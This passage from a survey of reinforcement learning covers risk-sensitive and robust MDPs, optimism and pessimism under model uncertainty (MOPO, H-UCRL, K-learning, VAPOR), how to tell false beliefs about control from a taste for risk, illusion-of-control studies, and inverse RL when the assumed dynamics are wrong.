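Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, treat the two approaches as special cases of one problem, in which an adversary may choose any transition probabilities but incurs a penalty that depends on the choice. If the penalty is zero inside a set and infinite outside it, the problem is an ordinary robust Markov decision process. If the penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, the agent is risk-averse and applies the entropic formula at each step. They prove that any given policy has the same value in the robust and risk-sensitive versions. The worst-case transition probabilities can also depend only on the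 state and action, without varying over time.

Zhang and colleagues, however, keep η the same at every step, so with discounting the result differs from the entropic value of the total return. In the entropic value of a discounted return, later rewards have smaller weights inside the exponential, so the effective η shrinks by a factor of γ per step. With γ = 0.99, it falls to 37% of its original value after 100 steps. Keeping η constant therefore makes the objective more risk-averse about distant events.

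In 2012, Osogami rewrote the problem of maximizing an exponential utility as a robust problem with a KL penalty, according to *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of robust Markov decision processes. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* (2022) connects the entropic formula to a limit on the average divergence over the states the system visits. The worst-case dynamics can then diverge more in states where bad luck does the most damage, which isn't possible when each state-action pair has a separate limit.

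The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent used the version with a penalty to describe people who make decisions with a model they don't fully trust. In their interpretation, such a person may have no particular dislike of risk, and the parameter that looks like risk aversion measures how wrong the person fears the model could be.

Setting a limit on KL divergence usually takes more computation than setting a fixed penalty weight, because the planner has to find the weight at which the worst-case model's divergence equals the limit. With a single KL limit for each state-action pair, the planner can find this weight by bisection, repeatedly halving the range that contains it. *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2021) points out that bisection no longer works when several KL limits apply at once. A designer might want several limits to make better use of past data and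 avoid an overcautious policy.

### Learning the pessimistic dynamics

*Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic* (Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco, 2025) introduces rsVAC, which extends VMBPO's approach to risk-averse agents and allows random rewards, which VMBPO doesn't. rsVAC learns nature's choice of q directly, so it avoids averaging exponentials, which made one variant of VMBPO less stable.

Their example of how risk attitudes matter is a choice between three actions. The first gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, the second gives 4 with probability 0.5 and otherwise 0, and the third always gives 1. A risk-neutral agent prefers the second, which averages 2. At η = 1 the three are worth 7.70, 3.33 and 1, so the agent chooses the first. At η = −1 they are worth 0.11, 0.67 and 1, so it chooses the third.

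The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It fits one pair of neural networks to real data, to predict the next state and the reward.
2. It trains a second pair to predict better outcomes if η is positive or worse ones if η is negative, with a penalty for departing from the first pair.
3. Starting from states in the real data, it simulates one step at a time with the second pair.
4. It trains a value network and a policy on the simulated steps, after correcting each reward for the departure from the first pair.

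Here the first pair is p̂ and the second is q. For a risk-seeking agent, the exact version of the objective can only improve with each round, because the model and the policy are both chosen to raise it. For a risk-averse agent, the policy is chosen to raise the objective and the model to lower it, so that guarantee is lost. The method of Granados and colleagues can also take a KL budget for each transition and adjust η to match.

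The first test of rsVAC used a grid where the agent had to reach a goal near a cliff and its moves were sometimes random. In 1,000 episodes with each policy, the risk-seeking agent (η = 1) took the shortest route and occasionally fell. The risk-averse agent (η = −2) took a longer route that avoided the cliff entirely. A risk-neutral agent trained by Q-learning took a route between the two and rarely fell.

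In another task, an agent moved around a square with some noise in its movements. It could earn up to 100 by leaving through the bottom edge close to a corner, but it lost 100 if it left through either side. At η = 0.5 it usually left close to a corner, while at η = −0.5 it stayed near the middle. At η = 0.01, which is almost risk-neutral, it mostly chose the area in between.

The main tests used three simulated robots, with random noise added to their rewards in one part of the environment. The noise had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, so a risk-neutral agent had no reason to avoid it. Over ten training runs per robot, rsVAC learned to stay out of the noisy area and earned higher returns than three other risk-averse methods. One of those methods, mean-variance policy iteration, also learned to avoid the noise on all three robots.

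In these tests, an agent could get η badly wrong and still learn to avoid the noisy area. The mean-and-variance formula is exact for normally distributed noise, so at η = −1 each step in that area carries a penalty of (1/2) × 100 = 50, far more than the reward these robots usually get in a step.

Granados and colleagues also removed the penalty from the rewards that trained the value network in all the tasks with continuous movement, because the penalty made learning unstable and didn't seem to affect the agent's attitude to risk. In the robot tests, removing it would double the amount the noise takes off the score, from 50 to 100 per step, because nature's choice of q would no longer add anything back. Removing it could also change the agent's decision in the standard gamble. At η = 0.5, the best q gives the risky action a success probability of 0.97. The action is then worth −3.17 with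 the penalty, so the agent plays safe, but −0.26 without it, so the agent gambles. The experiments show that changing η moves the agent's behavior in the intended direction, but they don't show that the practical algorithm maximizes the entropic value for the chosen η.

### Tests with changed dynamics

Granados and colleagues trained and tested each agent in the same environment, so their results don't show whether pessimistic planning compensates for a wrong model. Ito and Kashima came closer to testing this. They adapted soft actor-critic, a widely used maximum entropy method that learns a policy and a value function without a dynamics model. They trained it to swing up and balance a simulated 1-meter pendulum, then tested the trained policies on pendulums of 1.25 and 1.5 meters without further training, so the training environment served as an inaccurate model of the test environments.

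Policies trained with five values of η between −0.02 and 0.02 performed similarly on the original pendulum, but the more risk-averse ones deteriorated less when its length changed. At η = −0.02, the distribution of costs hardly changed. With the 1.5-meter pendulum, the risk-neutral policy had a new cluster of high-cost episodes. Risk-seeking policies were less robust to the change. Training failed when η was above 0.03 or below −0.03, because the exponentials made it numerically unstable.

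This result is encouraging, but it comes from one task, and Ito and Kashima selected a single trained policy for each value of η. It also doesn't fit the theory very well. They prove that in a deterministic environment the best policy is the same for every η, and the simulated pendulum moves deterministically once it has started. The difference in robustness must therefore come from something outside the theorem, such as the limits of the neural networks, the way η affects their training, or the choice of policies to test.

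## Planning with uncertainty about the model

The risk-averse agents of the last section don't distinguish well-established odds from a guess, but an agent that tracks its uncertainty about the model can tell them apart. Suppose the risky action in the standard gamble succeeds with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and the agent considers the two equally likely. The action is worth −1 in the first case and −9 in the second. An agent that averages over its belief values it at −5, an optimist that plans with the better model values it at −1, and a pessimist that plans with the worse one values it at −9. The safe action is still worth −2, so only the optimist chooses the risky one.

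For a single play the optimist is wrong, because its choice yields 3 less on average than the alternative. If the choice repeats, though, what the agent learns may be worth more than 3. Suppose one try would reveal the true odds. Half the time, the agent would discover that the risky action is worth −1 and gain 1 in every later round by taking it, so the average gain is 0.5 per later round. The total average gain exceeds the initial loss of 3 if more than six rounds follow.

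A real try shows only a win or a loss. After one win, the agent should put the probability of the good odds at 0.9, so the next gamble is worth −1.8, barely better than playing safe. Working backward through all the possible results shows that the first try is worthwhile only if the game lasts at least ten rounds, compared with eight if one try revealed the odds.

Data will correct this kind of optimism but not a taste for risk. In the ordinary standard gamble, an agent might start by considering every success probability equally plausible, and plan with a probability two standard deviations above its average estimate. At first, it treats success as certain and gambles. After winning two of ten tries, it plans with a success probability of 0.49, values the risky action at −5.1 and plays safe. A risk-seeking agent with η = 1 and the same average estimate, 0.25, values the risky action at −1.39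 and still gambles.

### Estimating uncertainty with an ensemble

A single neural network usually doesn't indicate how much data supports a prediction. The common remedy is an *ensemble*, a group of networks that learn from the same data but start from different random weights. Their predictions tend to agree where data is plentiful and diverge where it is scarce, so their disagreement can be used to estimate model uncertainty.

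Seyde, Schwarting and colleagues, in *Learning to Plan Optimistically*, turn this estimate into an attitude with a single coefficient, here called κ:

score = average predicted return + κ × standard deviation of the members' predicted returns

In the example above, the two members predict −1 and −9. Their average is −5 and their standard deviation is 4, so the score is −5 + 4κ. The optimist corresponds to κ = 1 and the pessimist to κ = −1. The agent gambles if κ is above 0.75.

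The standard deviation here has to be calculated across the members' predicted averages. In the standard gamble with known odds, single outcomes always have a standard deviation of 4, but well-trained members all predict an average of −8, so the standard deviation across their predictions is close to zero.

Ensembles can fail because their members share the same data. If an agent has tried the risky action once and won, and every member predicts the observed frequency of winning, they all predict certain success even though the agent knows almost nothing about the action. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020) point out in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* that neural networks don't in general give well-calibrated margins of error, although later adjustment can improve them.

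According to Curi and colleagues, some ensemble planners save computation by drawing a new dynamics model at every simulated step, so they share PILCO's mistake of treating successive errors as independent. One version of PETS, an ensemble planner from 2018, avoids this mistake by using the same ensemble member throughout a simulated sequence.

### Short rollouts

An agent can limit the damage from model errors without measuring its uncertainty. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) introduced MBPO, which starts each simulation from a state in the agent's recorded experience. It simulates k steps with the current policy, then trains the policy on both simulated and real steps. As Rawat explains, the model needs to be accurate only over short stretches near states the agent has visited, while a learned value function accounts for the rest of the task.

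The method's guarantee limits how far the real return can fall below the return on these branched sequences. For rewards between 0 and 1, one can write the limit as

2H × (Hγ^k × ε_π + k × ε_m)

Here ε_m is the model error and ε_π is how far the current policy has moved from the one that collected the data, both measured in total variation. Adding a simulated step lowers the policy term by γ^k × ε_π and raises the model term by ε_m, so even one step improves the bound only if ε_m is smaller than ε_π. If ε_m is half of ε_π and γ is 0.99, the best length is 69 steps.

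The bound is only a qualitative guide. With ε_π = 0.1 and ε_m = 0.05, it allows a shortfall of about 1,690 at the best length, even though no policy can earn more than 100.

Very short simulations can make an agent shortsighted. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example in which the simulations shrink to their starting states, and the agent learns to ignore later rewards if nothing else accounts for them. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) keeps MBPO's design but estimates where the model is reliable and adapts the simulations accordingly.

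Short rollouts, like a shorter planning horizon, don't help when the model is wrong about the first step. Rawat's 2026 survey still presents them as a sound way to use an imperfect model.

### Pessimism when no more data will come

If an agent has to learn from a fixed dataset, it can't recover the price of an experiment, because it won't get to update its model. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, add a penalty for uncertainty to MBPO:

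penalized reward = r(s,a) − λ × u(s,a)

where u(s,a) is an upper limit on the model's error for that state and action, measured here in total variation. For rewards between 0 and 1, setting λ to γH covers the resulting error in value, so the penalized return in the model is never higher than the real return. In the example with two possible odds, a model that predicts 0.5 can be wrong by 0.4 and the returns have a range of 10. The penalty is 4, which brings the score from −5 to the pessimist's −9.

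A policy that maximizes this lower bound is also guaranteed a real return at least as high as that of any other policy π, minus 2λ times the total u that π accumulates in the model. If the dataset covers a good policy well, u should be small along that policy's path, and the agent should do nearly as well or better.

In practice the penalty is a heuristic. At γ = 0.99 the theory sets λ to 99, so an uncertainty of 0.01 would cancel almost all of the largest possible reward. Yu and colleagues instead let the designer choose λ. For u they use the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member predicts, and they acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. The estimate also includes randomness in the outcomes themselves. Suppose an action succeeds 95% of the time and the agent has ample data on it. The reward averages −0.5 with a standard deviation of 2.2, so at λ = 1 the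 action would score −2.7, below the safe action's −2.

*MOReL* (2020), which Kidambi and colleagues developed at about the same time, replaces the gradual penalty with a cutoff. It measures the largest distance between any two ensemble members' predictions. If this distance exceeds a threshold, the simulation stops and the agent receives a large negative reward. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a transition to a state called HALT, which the agent can't leave. Below the threshold, the agent uses the model's predictions without a penalty. Yu and colleagues argue that their gradual penalty lets an agent pass briefly through unfamiliar states and return to familiar ones.

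They tested MOPO on 12 datasets from D4RL, a benchmark in which random play scores about 0 and an expert about 100. MOPO had a higher average score than MBPO on 11 of them, though the scores often varied widely over its six training runs. Four of the datasets show how much the result depends on the data:

| Dataset | Plain imitation | MBPO | MOPO | Best method without a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
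| Hopper, mixed | 11.8 | 49.8 | 67.5 | 10.8 |
| Half-Cheetah, medium-expert | 35.8 | 9.7 | 63.3 | 51.7 |
| Walker2D, medium | 6.6 | 12.7 | 17.8 | 81.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 111.9 | 56.0 | 23.7 | 4.0 |

MOPO did best on the mixed datasets, which contain the varied experience of an agent in training. The "medium" datasets come from a single, partly trained policy, and Yu and colleagues suspect that the actions in them vary too little for the model to learn much.

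A pessimistic agent can still move away from the behavior in its data. In another test, the agent had to make a robot jump after learning from recordings of it running forward. The best recorded episode earned 1,809 under the new reward, while MBPO averaged 2,971 and MOPO 4,017. When the task was to make a four-legged robot run at an angle, MBPO earned only 14 and MOPO 2,531, so short rollouts alone were evidently not enough for that task.

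The last row of the D4RL table shows a weakness that has persisted. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often fails to match an expert even when the dataset includes the expert's behavior. The guarantee would rule this out if the error estimate were valid and sufficiently small, so the estimate or the choice of λ is a likely cause. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats MOPO's penalty and MOReL's early stopping as parts that a designer can combine with each other and with COMBO, a later method built on MOPO. The idea of penalizing uncertainty has therefore outlasted the original algorithms, but it still depends on a good uncertainty estimate.

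### Optimism through hallucinated controls

An agent that can collect more data has a reason to try actions whose effects it is unsure of, if they might be good. One classical approach searches for the best combination of a policy and a model, among all the models that the data hasn't ruled out. This search is usually too hard, but Curi and colleagues' method, H-UCRL, does it with an ordinary planner.

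Their model predicts the next state with a margin of error that reflects model uncertainty. The planner then uses

next state = predicted state + margin × h + noise

where h can take any value between −1 and 1 in each dimension. The planner chooses h as if it were another set of controls, which is why Curi and colleagues call these inputs "hallucinated". When the agent acts, it carries out only the real action.

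If the model gives the risky action a success probability of 0.5 with a margin of 0.4, the planner sets h to 1, plans with a success probability of 0.9 and gambles. The method deliberately has the planner assume that it can influence the dynamics through h, but unlike exact inference, it doesn't extend this influence to the noise. Once the agent knows that the success probability is 0.2, the margin is zero and the planner values the gamble at −8, whereas exact inference still values it at −1.61.

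The method's guarantee is a bound on *regret*, the total shortfall in reward compared with an agent that follows the best policy from the start. If the real dynamics always stay within the margins, then for some models, including common Gaussian process models, regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. However, the bound can grow exponentially with the number of steps in an episode, and there is no such proof for neural networks in general.

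Curi and colleagues compared H-UCRL with a planner that averages over its uncertainty and with *Thompson sampling*, which draws one model from the agent's belief before each episode and follows the best policy for that model. In one task, the agent had to swing up a pendulum and got a reward only near the top. All three methods succeeded when movement carried no penalty. The averaging planner succeeded only sometimes with a moderate penalty, and only H-UCRL succeeded when that penalty was doubled. The averaging planner had rated staying still as the best option.

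H-UCRL also learned faster on Half-Cheetah at every penalty level, including zero. On two robot-arm tasks with rewards that guided the arm all the way to the goal, the methods performed equally well. Optimism seems to help when the agent has to give up reward for some time before it can find anything better.

Thompson sampling may have done poorly because the ensemble had only five members. One member might make optimistic predictions for one part of a task and another member for the next part, while no single member makes them for the whole task. H-UCRL can combine the optimistic predictions at each step, so it needs accurate error margins only for one-step predictions.

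Later methods simplify the optimism or apply it elsewhere. A version of H-UCRL in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (2024) draws several plausible next states at random and keeps the one with the highest reward. This takes little compute but favors immediate rewards. Seyde and colleagues train one policy with a positive κ to collect data and another with κ = 0 to perform the task. They report an average improvement of more than 30% on visual control tasks with sparse rewards and 15% on standard ones. *Optimistic World Models* (2026), described earlier, biases the model itself and proves convergence only for small tasks. The evidence that deliberate optimism helps in practice still comes mainly from simulated tasks where exploration is difficult.

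### The objection to control as inference

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) argues that common forms of control as inference leave out uncertainty about the model, even though they are framed in terms of probability. In these methods, the probability that an action counts as "optimal" depends on the exponential of its expected reward, so it differs from the agent's belief about whether that action is the best one.

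In one example, an agent chooses repeatedly among N actions. One gives a reward of 1, another gives either +2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability, and the rest give slightly less than 1. Trying the uncertain action once reveals its reward, so the agent should try it first if many rounds remain. Compared with an agent that already knew the reward, it loses nothing if the reward is +2 and loses 3 if it is −2, for an average regret of 1.5.

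Thompson sampling has a regret of 2, because it may choose safe actions for a few rounds before it draws the model in which the uncertain action gives a high reward. Soft Q-learning, a standard method derived from control as inference, uses only the average rewards, which are 0 for the uncertain action and about 1 for each of the others. With 100 actions and a temperature of 1, it tries the uncertain action about once in 270 rounds. A lower temperature makes this rarer, and even at the best temperature the regret grows in proportion to N.

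K-learning, which O'Donoghue introduced in 2018, repairs this with a small change. It applies the exponential formula to the agent's belief about each action's value Q:

(1/β) log E[exp(β × Q)]

The average is over the models the agent considers possible, and Q already averages over chance. If β is 1, the risky action has the following values.

| What the agent knows about the odds | Exact inference | Inference with fixed dynamics | K-learning |
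|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.1, equally likely | −0.69 | −5 | −1.69 |
| Exactly 0.5 | −0.69 | −5 | −5 |
| Exactly 0.2 | −1.61 | −8 | −8 |

Both forms of control as inference treat the first two rows the same, although an experiment is useful only in the first. K-learning gambles about 58% of the time in the first row and about 5% in the second, because its optimism disappears when the uncertainty is removed.

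For longer tasks, the exact formula is hard to compute, so K-learning uses an upper bound. It adds a bonus of σ²β/(2n) to the expected reward, where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state and σ is a constant. It also changes β on a fixed schedule. With suitable beliefs, its regret guarantee matches the best one for Thompson sampling up to logarithmic factors.

O'Donoghue and colleagues tested this on DeepSea, a grid where the agent finds the only reward by moving right at every step, with a small penalty for each of those moves. On a 20-step grid, an agent that moves at random succeeds about once in a million episodes. Learning times for K-learning and Thompson sampling stayed manageable as the grid grew, while soft Q-learning failed on larger grids. The pattern was the same with neural networks, where K-learning and Thompson sampling used ensembles of 20.

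The objection concerns exploration, and O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that methods based on control as inference can work very well when exploration isn't the bottleneck. The objection doesn't undermine Levine's recommendation to hold the dynamics fixed to remove optimism about chance outcomes, but an agent can do this correctly and still never find out that its model is wrong.

### From optimism to pessimism with one parameter

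The formula in K-learning also works with a negative β, which makes the agent cautious about its model. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, use one variational principle to cover this range. It includes planning with a known model, planning with the average over a belief, and worst-case planning as limiting cases. For the belief that the odds are 0.9 or 0.1, the formula gives:

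| β | Value of the risky action |
|---|---|
| very large | −1 |
| 1 | −1.69 |
| 0.5 | −2.35 |
| near 0 | −5 |
| −1 | −8.31 |
| very large and negative | −9 |

The agent gambles if β is above about 0.69. This β can differ from the η that sets its attitude to chance, so a designer could make an agent curious about unknown odds and indifferent to known risks. Grau-Moya and colleagues demonstrated their method only in a simulated grid, and the principle doesn't determine which β a task needs. In the repeated gamble, the right β depends on how many rounds remain.

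### Consistent exploration and how fast it should fade

*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) argues that control as inference should have computed the probability, given the agent's belief, that the optimal policy would reach a particular state and take a particular action there.

An agent that chooses actions by their probability of being optimal explores more efficiently if it assumes that it reached its current state along an optimal path. In the paper's example, an agent can walk along a chain of states towards a final reward that is either +1 or −1, or leave at any point. Every step slightly reduces its total reward. Before the first step, walking and leaving are equally likely to be optimal. If the agent uses those probabilities at every state, it keeps leaving partway, which can't be optimal whether the final reward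 is +1 or −1, and the number of episodes it needs to reach the end grows exponentially with the chain's length. If it instead conditions on having come this far along an optimal path, it always continues after the first step and reaches the end after two episodes on average.

Computing these probabilities exactly is usually too hard, so Tarbouriech and colleagues developed an approximation called VAPOR. For a single choice, it finds the action probabilities λ(a) that maximize

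Σ λ(a) × [average value of a + σ(a) × √(−2 log λ(a))]

where σ(a) measures the uncertainty about the action's value. With the odds at 0.9 or 0.1, σ is 4 for the risky action and 0 for the safe one, and VAPOR gambles 35% of the time. When the agent knows the odds, both uncertainties are zero and it never gambles. K-learning is closely related to a version of VAPOR in which every state and action has to share one temperature.

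VAPOR learned faster than K-learning and Thompson sampling on large versions of DeepSea. A simplified version for neural networks matched a standard agent's best median score on 57 Atari games with about half as much experience. It needed about two-thirds as much experience as the standard agent with an ordinary entropy bonus.

A more recent theoretical paper, *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, examines how quickly such bonuses should shrink when an agent adds expected information gain to the reward. After 100 tries, the typical error in an action's estimated value has fallen to about a tenth of its initial size, but the information gain has fallen to about a hundredth. If the weight on information gain stays fixed, the bonus can become too small to bring the agent back to a good action whose early results were poor by chance. The agent may then never try that action again, and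 its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

Taking the square root of the information gain and scaling it to the range of possible values fixes this. For a fixed reward function, the corrected agent's guarantee is no better than that of a simple bonus based on how often the agent has tried each action. The corrected agent has an advantage over bonuses tailored to one reward function when the goals depend on the data it has collected. The same paper cites EUBRL, a 2026 method that adds a variable for model uncertainty to the control-as-inference framework. EUBRL's regret guarantee holds for every environment, whereas those for K-learning and VAPOR hold on average over the agent's prior belief.

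## Telling a false belief about control from a taste for risk

An observer can't tell from a single risky choice in the standard gamble why the agent made it. The agent may know the true odds and like risk, with an η above about 0.80. It may instead be risk-neutral and believe that the risky action succeeds more than 80% of the time. Or it may have a milder taste for risk and a smaller mistake about the odds.

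The difference matters to anyone who wants to help the agent, because a person who gambles because they misjudge the odds would want to be corrected, but one who likes risk would want to be left alone.

### Changing the payoffs

One test is to divide all the payoffs by ten. The safe action then pays −0.2, and the risky one pays 0 or −1. A risk-neutral agent that believes the chance of success is 0.9 values the gamble at −0.1 and still takes it. An agent with η = 1 and correct beliefs values the gamble at −0.70 and takes the safe action.

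This works because dividing the payoffs by ten has the same effect on the agent's choices as dividing η by ten. An agent with an η above about 8 would still gamble, but the observer can keep shrinking the payoffs. With small enough payoffs, any agent of this kind is almost risk-neutral, so its choices depend only on its beliefs.

The observer can then measure the belief by varying the safe payment. Suppose the gamble pays 0 or −0.1, a hundredth of the original amounts. The agent with η = 1 accepts any safe payment above −0.079. A risk-neutral agent would do the same if it put the chance of success at 0.21, close to the true 0.2. The agent with the false belief accepts only payments above −0.01. After measuring an agent's belief, the observer can infer its η from its choices at the original payoffs.

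The test is harder when an agent's choices are noisy. If an agent with the false belief chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(value), it gambles 73% of the time at the original payoffs but 52% at a tenth of them, because the two actions are then nearly equal in value. An agent with η = 1 that chooses the same way goes from 60% to 38%. Telling 52% from 38% takes a hundred choices or more.

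The test can also mislead if the agent's taste for risk doesn't follow the entropic formula. For example, an agent might rank actions by the average of their best 20% of outcomes. Such an agent values the gamble at 0 whatever the size of the loss, so it keeps gambling as the payoffs shrink, as an agent with a false belief would.

Swapping the payoffs distinguishes a false belief about control from a taste for risk. Suppose the outcome that used to pay 0 now pays −10, and the other now pays 0. The gamble's true average is −2, and the observer also offers a safe −5. An agent that thinks the first outcome has a 0.9 chance values the gamble at −9 and takes the −5, whereas both kinds of risk-seeking agent take the gamble.

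### Asking for forecasts and showing outcomes

The observer can also ask the agent how often it expects to win. An agent with a false belief will answer 0.9, while one that likes risk will answer 0.2. If the agent is a planner with a learned model, its designer can read this number directly from the model.

However, a correct forecast doesn't prove that the agent likes risk. A planner might forecast a 0.2 chance of success and still evaluate every plan as if the chance were 0.9. Exact inference is even harder to identify, because it scores each action in the standard gamble the same way an agent with η = 1 does. Changing the payoffs or the odds won't distinguish the two, so the only way to tell whether the gambling is a mistake is to find out what the designer intended.

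Real outcomes correct an agent's false belief but don't change its taste for risk. The more firmly the agent holds the belief, the longer the correction takes. If it treats its estimate of 0.9 as though it came from 100 earlier tries, about 17 real tries with typical results will bring the estimate below 0.8, and the agent will switch to the safe action.

### Two kinds of overestimated control

People use "overestimating control" for two different mistakes. One is to expect the best outcome, as if the agent could choose how chance events turn out. The other is to expect the most likely outcome, as if an action always had its usual result.

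Both appear in a list of human biases that Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, wrote as changes to Bellman's equation. For the mistake they call optimism, the planning dynamics are

q(s'|s,a) ∝ p(s'|s,a) × exp(ω × [r(s,a,s') + γV(s')])

where ω sets the strength of the bias. At ω = 1 these are the posterior dynamics of exact inference, but the agent averages values under q without any penalty for departing from p. It therefore gambles more readily. In the standard gamble it takes the risky action once ω is above about 0.28.

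For the mistake they call the illusion of control, the formula is

q(s'|s,a) = p(s'|s,a)^n / Σ p(s''|s,a)^n

where the sum runs over all the possible next states. With n = 1 the agent is correct. As n grows, it treats the likeliest outcome as more and more certain, and as n approaches 0, it treats all the possible outcomes as equally likely. Rewards don't appear in the formula at all.

With n = 2, the agent squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose the risky action succeeds with probability 0.7. The agent plans with 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.84, values the action at −1.6 and gambles, although the true average is −3. But in the standard gamble, where the probability is 0.2, it plans with 0.04/(0.04 + 0.64) ≈ 0.06 and values the action at −9.4, so it would accept a certain −9 to avoid a gamble that averages −8.

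| True chance of success | Chance the agent plans with (n = 2) | Value it gives the gamble | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.06 | −9.4 | −8 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −5 | −5 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | −1.6 | −3 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.1 | −1 |

Overestimated control of this kind makes an agent reckless when success is likely and too cautious when it is unlikely. No value of n makes the agent take the standard gamble, because even n = 0 raises its estimate of the chance of success only to 0.5. The bias looks most like risk-seeking in tasks where actions usually work. In a grid where a move succeeds 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time, an agent with n = 2 thinks it slips to each side only 1.5% of the time, so it will walk along the edge of a hole that a planner with the correct probabilities would stay away from.

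The two mistakes also have opposite effects on how an agent values a lottery ticket. If a ticket wins 1% of the time, an agent that expects the best outcome overrates it, while an agent with n = 2 underrates it, putting the chance of winning at about one in 10,000.

The tests above distinguish four agents that all take the standard gamble:

| Agent | Payoffs divided by ten | Payoffs swapped, safe action pays −5 | Forecast of success |
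|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, believes 0.9 | gambles | safe | 0.9 |
| Forecasts 0.2 but always plans with 0.9 | gambles | safe | 0.2 |
| Likes risk (η = 1), believes 0.2 | safe | gambles | 0.2 |
| Expects the best outcome (ω = 1) | safe | gambles | over 0.99 |

The last row assumes that the agent believes the probabilities it plans with. The agent's optimism depends on the size of the rewards, so dividing the payoffs by ten lowers its estimate of success to 0.40 and it chooses the safe option. A designer who relied on the scaling test alone would mistake this agent for one that likes risk.

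### Do people think they control chance?

Langer (1975) introduced the phrase "illusion of control" in *The Illusion of Control* and defined it as expecting a higher personal chance of success than the objective odds justify. This definition is closer to expecting the best outcome than to the formula with n. Langer predicted that people would become overconfident in games of chance that had features of games of skill, such as competition, choice, familiarity and involvement. In one study, people cut cards against a confident or a nervous opponent. In another, only some people chose their lottery ticket.

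Langer's lottery study became the best-known evidence for the effect. People who had chosen their ticket were more reluctant to sell or exchange it, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. But Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that this reluctance doesn't require a false belief. The tickets showed football players, letters or symbols, so people may simply have liked the ones they chose. They may also have expected more regret if they gave up a ticket they had picked and it won. Either reason would be a preference, which Langer's measure can't distinguish from a false belief.

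Other researchers had already had trouble reproducing the result. A blog post, *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), quotes a 1995 paper by Kühberger and colleagues, who tried to replicate the findings of Langer and of another group in four experiments and failed each time. However, *The deployment of personal luck* (2002) reports that people who had a choice in a game of chance estimated a higher chance of winning. These estimates measure belief directly, so liking a ticket can't explain them as easily.

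Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants. In the first seven, people either chose their lottery options or received them at random. Choosing had no detectable effect on how likely people felt they were to win or how much they bet. In one lottery, a winning bet on a single number from 1 to 6 paid six times the stake, and both groups bet an average of 21 cents out of 50.

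A later experiment checked whether bets were a sensitive enough measure. When all six numbers had a 35% chance of winning, people who chose a number and people who didn't both bet 18 cents on average. When the chances ranged from 10% to 60%, so that choosing gave people real control, the choosers bet 25 cents and the others bet 20.

A difference did appear in four further experiments, in which people estimated probabilities. In a lottery with three identical-looking boxes, people who had chosen their box gave it a 35.6% chance of winning on average, compared with 32.1% among those who had received one at random.

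Klusowski and colleagues argue that such a gap can exist even if choosing changes nobody's mind. Suppose one person in ten already believes that the middle box has a 60% chance of winning, and everyone else thinks the three boxes are equally likely to win. If people choose, those who favor the middle box will take it, and the average estimate for the chosen box will be 36%. If they receive a box at random, the average will be 33.3%.

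To check this, the researchers looked at each person's estimate for the box they considered most likely to win. If choosing caused an illusion, that estimate should have been higher among people who had chosen, but it wasn't in any of the four experiments. About three-quarters or more of the people who rated every box considered them all equally likely.

This is strong evidence against the claim that choice alone creates an illusion of control, at least for small bets and mostly online participants. It doesn't rule out the other features Langer studied as causes, or explain why a minority of people thought identical boxes had different odds. Clark and Wohl (2021) still say that people are strongly drawn to useless actions, such as pressing an elevator button they know is disabled, but that the psychological mechanisms "remain elusive".

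### Inferring rewards under the wrong dynamics

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person whose behavior it explains knows how the environment works. If the person has a mistaken belief about the environment, the method can attribute the resulting behavior to a preference the person doesn't have.

Suppose a person thinks the risky action in the standard gamble succeeds 90% of the time, and chooses it 73% of the time. An observer knows that the true chance is 20%, that this person values playing safe at −2 and winning at 0, and tries to infer the value of losing. If people choose actions in proportion to exp(value), a rate of 73% means that the gamble is worth 1 more to the person than the safe action, or −1. Using the true 80% chance of losing, the observer concludes that a loss is worth −1.25. But the person thinks the chance of losing is only 10%, so a loss is really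 worth −10 to them. A machine that acted on the observer's estimate would choose a certain loss over the safe action.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, tested this problem in a simulated grid. The simulated user had mixed up the controls, so a button the user thought moved left might move down. The user acted sensibly given this belief but went the wrong way. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the user understood the controls, failed to recover the reward. It succeeded when given an estimate of the user's beliefs about the controls instead of the real dynamics.

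In that test, the user's beliefs were badly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for a wide class of models of behavior, even a small error in the assumed dynamics removes the guarantee that the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward. They presumed that almost correct dynamics would still give similar policies, but left this open.

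Skalse and Abate's later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), is more pessimistic. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1, where their rankings are opposite. A reward function that treats all policies as equal is at a distance of 0.5 from any that doesn't. They prove that no guarantee of a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions is possible, however small the error in the assumed dynamics.

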